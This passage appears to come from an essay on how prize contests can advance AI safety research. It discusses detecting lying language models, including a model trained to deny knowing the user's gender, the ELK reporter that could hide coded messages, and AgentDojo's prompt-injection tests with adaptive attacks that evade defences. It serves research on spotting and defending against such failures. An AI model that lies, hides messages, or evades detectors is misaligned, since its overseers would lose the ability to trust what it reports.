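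Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) show in *Did you lie?* how much the choice of stand-in matters. They count a model as lying when it says something it believes to be false. In the usual test, researchers tell a model to lie about facts it knows. They also trained 13 models to hide something. One believed that the user was a woman and used feminine word endings when translating the user's sentences into French, but it denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Its written reasoning showed that it was lying.

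Each detector's score was its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. Three of the detectors used the model's internal activity or the probabilities it gave to possible replies. They scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on models told to lie, but only 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65 on models trained to lie. The detector that scored 0.65 kept less than half of its lead over guessing, and the other two kept almost none.

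A contest scored on prompted lies would therefore have rewarded work that mostly didn't transfer. The best method on the trained models, which scored 0.82, was much simpler. Another language model read the written reasoning and judged whether the answer was a lie. That score is inflated because Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to confirm that their models were lying, which they acknowledge is circular. Proving that a model believes something other than what it says is a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build tests from lies that some method can already expose.

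### Judges, papers and contests for finding failures

Organisers can have human judges score entries instead of using a formula, as in BASALT. This works when people can see whether an entry did well. It doesn't help much with deception, because a judge who believes a lie will mark it as honest.

Prizes for papers let judges reward a promising idea before it produces good scores. But the result depends on the judges' opinions, and someone else still has to find out whether the idea works.

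Contests for finding failures avoid much of the difficulty, because confirming that a model did something harmful is usually easier than proving that it never will. In early 2025, thousands of people tried to make AI agents pursue 44 malicious goals, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Prophet Arena*. Researchers at Gray Swan AI and the UK institute turned the results of 1.8 million attempts into a benchmark of attacks that work on many models. A Kaggle contest on problems in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss drew more than 600 entries, which human jurors assessed. One entrant, ndurner, reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that one finding also held for another OpenAI model, o4-mini.

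These contests don't produce a defence, and the number of failures that entrants find doesn't show how many remain. The failures may also disappear in the next generation of models, as the Inverse Scaling Prize showed.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models usually get better at a task as developers make them larger and train them for longer. The Inverse Scaling Prize, held in 2022, offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which they get worse instead. Such tasks matter for safety because they may expose faults in training that more computing power would not fix.

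Under the contest rules described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), entrants submitted at least 300 questions with answers, results from several sizes of GPT-3, and an argument for why the task mattered. The organisers also ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to catch tasks that worked only because of a quirk of GPT-3. They paid people to answer a sample of questions from each winning task, because anyone can produce inverse scaling by marking the right answers as wrong. People agreed with the entrants' answers at least 98% of the time.

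The contest drew 99 entries, and 11 won third prizes of $5,000. One winning task added "not" to ordinary questions, for example by asking which of two things a beagle is not a type of. Larger models tended to answer as if the "not" weren't there. Another task asked models to repeat sentences exactly, including their spelling mistakes, and larger models were more likely to correct the mistakes. The organisers gave no second prizes or grand prize, mainly because no entry convincingly showed that the failure it found would have serious consequences in real use.

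The trends held across most of the model families tested, but many did not hold for larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the tasks on Google's PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four of the 11 tasks. On six it fell and then rose, and on one it improved. Adding one solved example to the prompt stopped the steady decline on the four tasks that had kept getting worse.

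Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain an easier, distracting task. Small models can't do either task, medium-sized ones do the distracting one, and the largest can ignore it. This explanation is a guess. A rising curve also didn't mean that PaLM had solved a task, since on several the largest model was still no better than the smallest.

So the private models protected the contest against findings that held for only one model family, but not against changes at scales nobody had tested. The prize's question has held up better than its tasks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested whether models get worse when they reason for longer. They found little sign of this on the prize's tasks, so they wrote new ones. In one, a model has to count two pieces of fruit while ignoring irrelevant puzzles. With five puzzles in the question, DeepSeek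 R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning grew longer. This shows that the prize led to further research, though not to independent adoption, since Ethan Perez worked on both projects.

### The Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran a contest on a theoretical problem with no data and no score. Suppose a camera is pointed at a diamond, and an AI model predicts what the camera will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the video will look normal, but the model's internal state may still contain information about the theft. The problem is to train a second program, the reporter, to use that internal state to answer truthfully whether the diamond is still there.

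But a reporter can also do well in training by giving the answers a person watching the video would believe. The two kinds of reporter give the same answers whenever the person is right, and people can only supply training answers for cases they understand.

In the contest described in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, entrants proposed ways of training the reporter, and the organisers looked for a counterexample, meaning an imaginable situation in which the method would fail. A proposal won at least $5,000 if no known counterexample defeated it, even if the organisers then thought of a new one. A proposal that was new to the organisers and especially promising could win $50,000.

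One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a truthful reporter would distinguish a real diamond from a picture of one. But a reporter could vary its answers at random among the possibilities that fit the video. A stronger idea, which won prizes, was to reward answers that help another AI model with its own task. The organisers replied that the reporter might hide a code in its answers about irrelevant details, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

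According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the organisers received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, but nobody won $50,000. The organisers were pleased with the quality and learned some new tricks and counterexamples, though most proposals explored approaches they had already considered. They admitted making "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly inconsistent standards.

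The contest therefore added little to the organisers' list of solutions for its cost. That may be too harsh a test, because one of the contest's main purposes was to help newcomers understand the problem well enough to work on it. The centre's later research on the problem focused on formalising the "presumption of independence", which concerns how to reason when there is no evidence that two things are connected. This was not among the main families of proposals in the contest results.

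### SafeBench

The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition awarded prizes for benchmarks that measure safety, not for methods that improve it. Nearly 100 entries competed for $250,000, according to the center's 2025 newsletter announcing the results, *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. Judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy it was to evaluate. Three entries won $50,000 each and five won $20,000 each.

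One first-prize winner, Cybench, contains 40 hacking exercises. The US and UK safety institutes and Anthropic were already using it when the center announced the prize, so the award can't have caused that adoption. By 2026 Anthropic's best models were scoring 100% on Cybench, and the company considered it saturated. Other benchmarks have the same problem. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

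AgentDojo, another first-prize winner, tests whether an AI agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the emails or files it reads. Researchers were still using it in May 2026, when *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compared 13 models on it. But *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that in some AgentDojo tasks, the hidden instruction replaces information the agent needs, such as the details of a bill it has to pay. The agent then fails the task even if it ignores the attack.

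More seriously, tests that use a fixed list of attacks share the weakness of the contest on altered images. In *AutoDojo* (2026), adaptive attacks got past many defences that had looked strong against fixed ones, even though the attacker learned only whether each attempt succeeded. A prize for benchmarks can produce widely used tools, but a benchmark result is still a stand-in score, so someone has to check that the winning benchmark measures what its name suggests.

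### A contest for detecting deceptive answers

Suppose an organiser has $300,000 in prize money for a contest on lie detection. Each entry is a program that reads a model's answer and the model's internal activity while producing it, then estimates the probability that the model is lying. The contest uses models with downloadable weights, so entrants can study their internals and the organiser can run the tests offline.

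The contest uses twelve families of models, where a family is a group that one team has trained, in one way, to hide one kind of thing. Entrants get four families to work with, two more supply the public leaderboard, and six stay hidden for the final. Different teams build the hidden families from different starting models, to guard against detectors that recognise only one way of making a model lie. The test should also include honest mistakes, or a detector could win by spotting false statements instead of lies.

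In *How to Host a Data Competition*, Anderson-Cook, Myers and colleagues (2019) describe a contest on finding radioactive material in cities. Their first simulated data all came from one street, so a team could have won by learning that street. They had the simulator rebuilt to produce much more varied streets. They also advise against cases that every entry will get right or every entry will get wrong, since these can't separate good entries from bad ones. The organisers of a lie-detection contest could check for such cases by running existing detectors first.

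Running such a contest mostly requires skilled work. For each kind of hidden behaviour, Cooney and colleagues wrote a description, generated about 2,000 questions, trained the models and checked the results, and they still had to drop one model that didn't lie consistently. Six families is also a small sample. If a detector's score typically varies by 0.10 from one family to another, its average over six has a standard error of about 0.04. The organisers should therefore share the prize among entries whose scores are too close to separate, since luck may otherwise decide the winner.

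The contest would use two metrics to guard against tuning to one formula. The public score would be balanced accuracy, averaged over families with equal weight. The organisers would also publish a list of five other measures and draw one at random after the deadline. To win, an entry would have to beat the baseline on both metrics.

One of the five should be the share of lies caught when the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. As with deepfakes, false alarms matter most when the target is rare. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, a detector that is right 82% of the time would flag about 18,000 honest answers for every 82 lies it caught. A detector that caught 73% of lies with 1% false alarms would flag about 1,000 honest answers for every 73 lies it caught.

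Drawing the scoring measure at random from a list adds some luck to the result, and entrants may resent losing on a measure they didn't prepare for. If the organisers already know which measure matters most, they should make it the main score. Publishing the list beforehand at least stops them from choosing a measure that suits an entrant they favour.

The organisers would run a simple baseline, the judge that reads a model's reasoning, on every model family, and tune it as much as a serious entrant would. This guards against rewarding a complicated method that does no better than a simple one, as happened with the unlearning entries on some datasets. It takes computing time and several weeks of someone's work. Because the organisers would probably use written reasoning to check that the models are lying, they should also run a version of the test in which neither the judge nor the entries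 can see that reasoning, so that the baseline doesn't have an unfair advantage.

Teams would submit their training code, and the organisers would run it from scratch on each hidden family. Many detectors need retraining anyway, because a program trained on one model's internal activity won't usually fit another's. Retraining also guards against entries that depend on adjustments made by hand. With 20 finalists, six families and three repeats, there would be 360 training runs. If each took ten hours on a processor that costs $3 an hour, the total would be about $11,000. Staff time would cost more, since research code often fails on someone else's machine. Strict limits on computing would also exclude some good methods that need a lot of it.

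The organisers would pay out $150,000 at the end of the contest, spend $75,000 on a second test a year later, and keep $75,000 for entries that did well in it. They would run the same code on models released during the year. They would also hire a team to train models specifically to fool the winning detectors, which Cooney and colleagues call an important next step. The second test would help identify methods that work only on the previous year's models or only until someone attacks them.

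Suppose the baseline scores 0.70 in the contest and the winner 0.80, and a year later they score 0.68 and 0.74. The winner's gain over the baseline has fallen from 0.10 to 0.06, so it has kept 60%. The organisers could pay the remaining money to any entry that keeps at least half of its gain. However, a first payment half as large may attract fewer teams, and someone has to stay responsible for the project. Marot and colleagues advise organisers to budget for at least a year of work after any contest.

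None of these choices would fix wrong labels. If the organisers mistook sincere errors for lies in every family, the mistake would affect both metrics and the follow-up. The contest could find detectors that are useful alongside other checks, but a win would not justify relying on a detector to certify that a model is honest.

### When would something else work better?

A grant is better than a contest when nobody yet knows how to recognise success. For lie detection, that means paying a few groups to build models whose beliefs they can verify before anyone runs a contest on those models. Grants also suit work that takes years, because a prize pays only afterwards and most entrants get nothing. Grants can also be much larger than prizes. The funder Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute a $75,000 prize for a study of forecasts about existential risk, but had already recommended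 $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research.

Open-ended prizes can also attract fewer entries over time. According to LessWrong, an online forum, the four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize between 2017 and 2019 drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries. The organisers blamed a lack of prestige and the demands on their own time.

A shared benchmark makes more sense than a contest when a trusted score exists and progress is likely to come from many small improvements over several years. Researchers can also report several scores instead of one. A contest can still start the process, as the Decathlon did for nnU-Net. The benchmark's maintainers would need to keep some of the test hidden and replace it regularly, for the reasons Sculley and colleagues give.

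If many methods already exist but it is unclear which ones work, a replication study is probably the best use of the money. Cooney and colleagues reran a well-known lie detector whose developers had reported catching at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. They found an error in the code that set the detector's threshold, and after they corrected it, the share of lies it caught fell to 73.2%. A contest might have missed this, because entrants have little reason to check an old result unless doing so helps them win.
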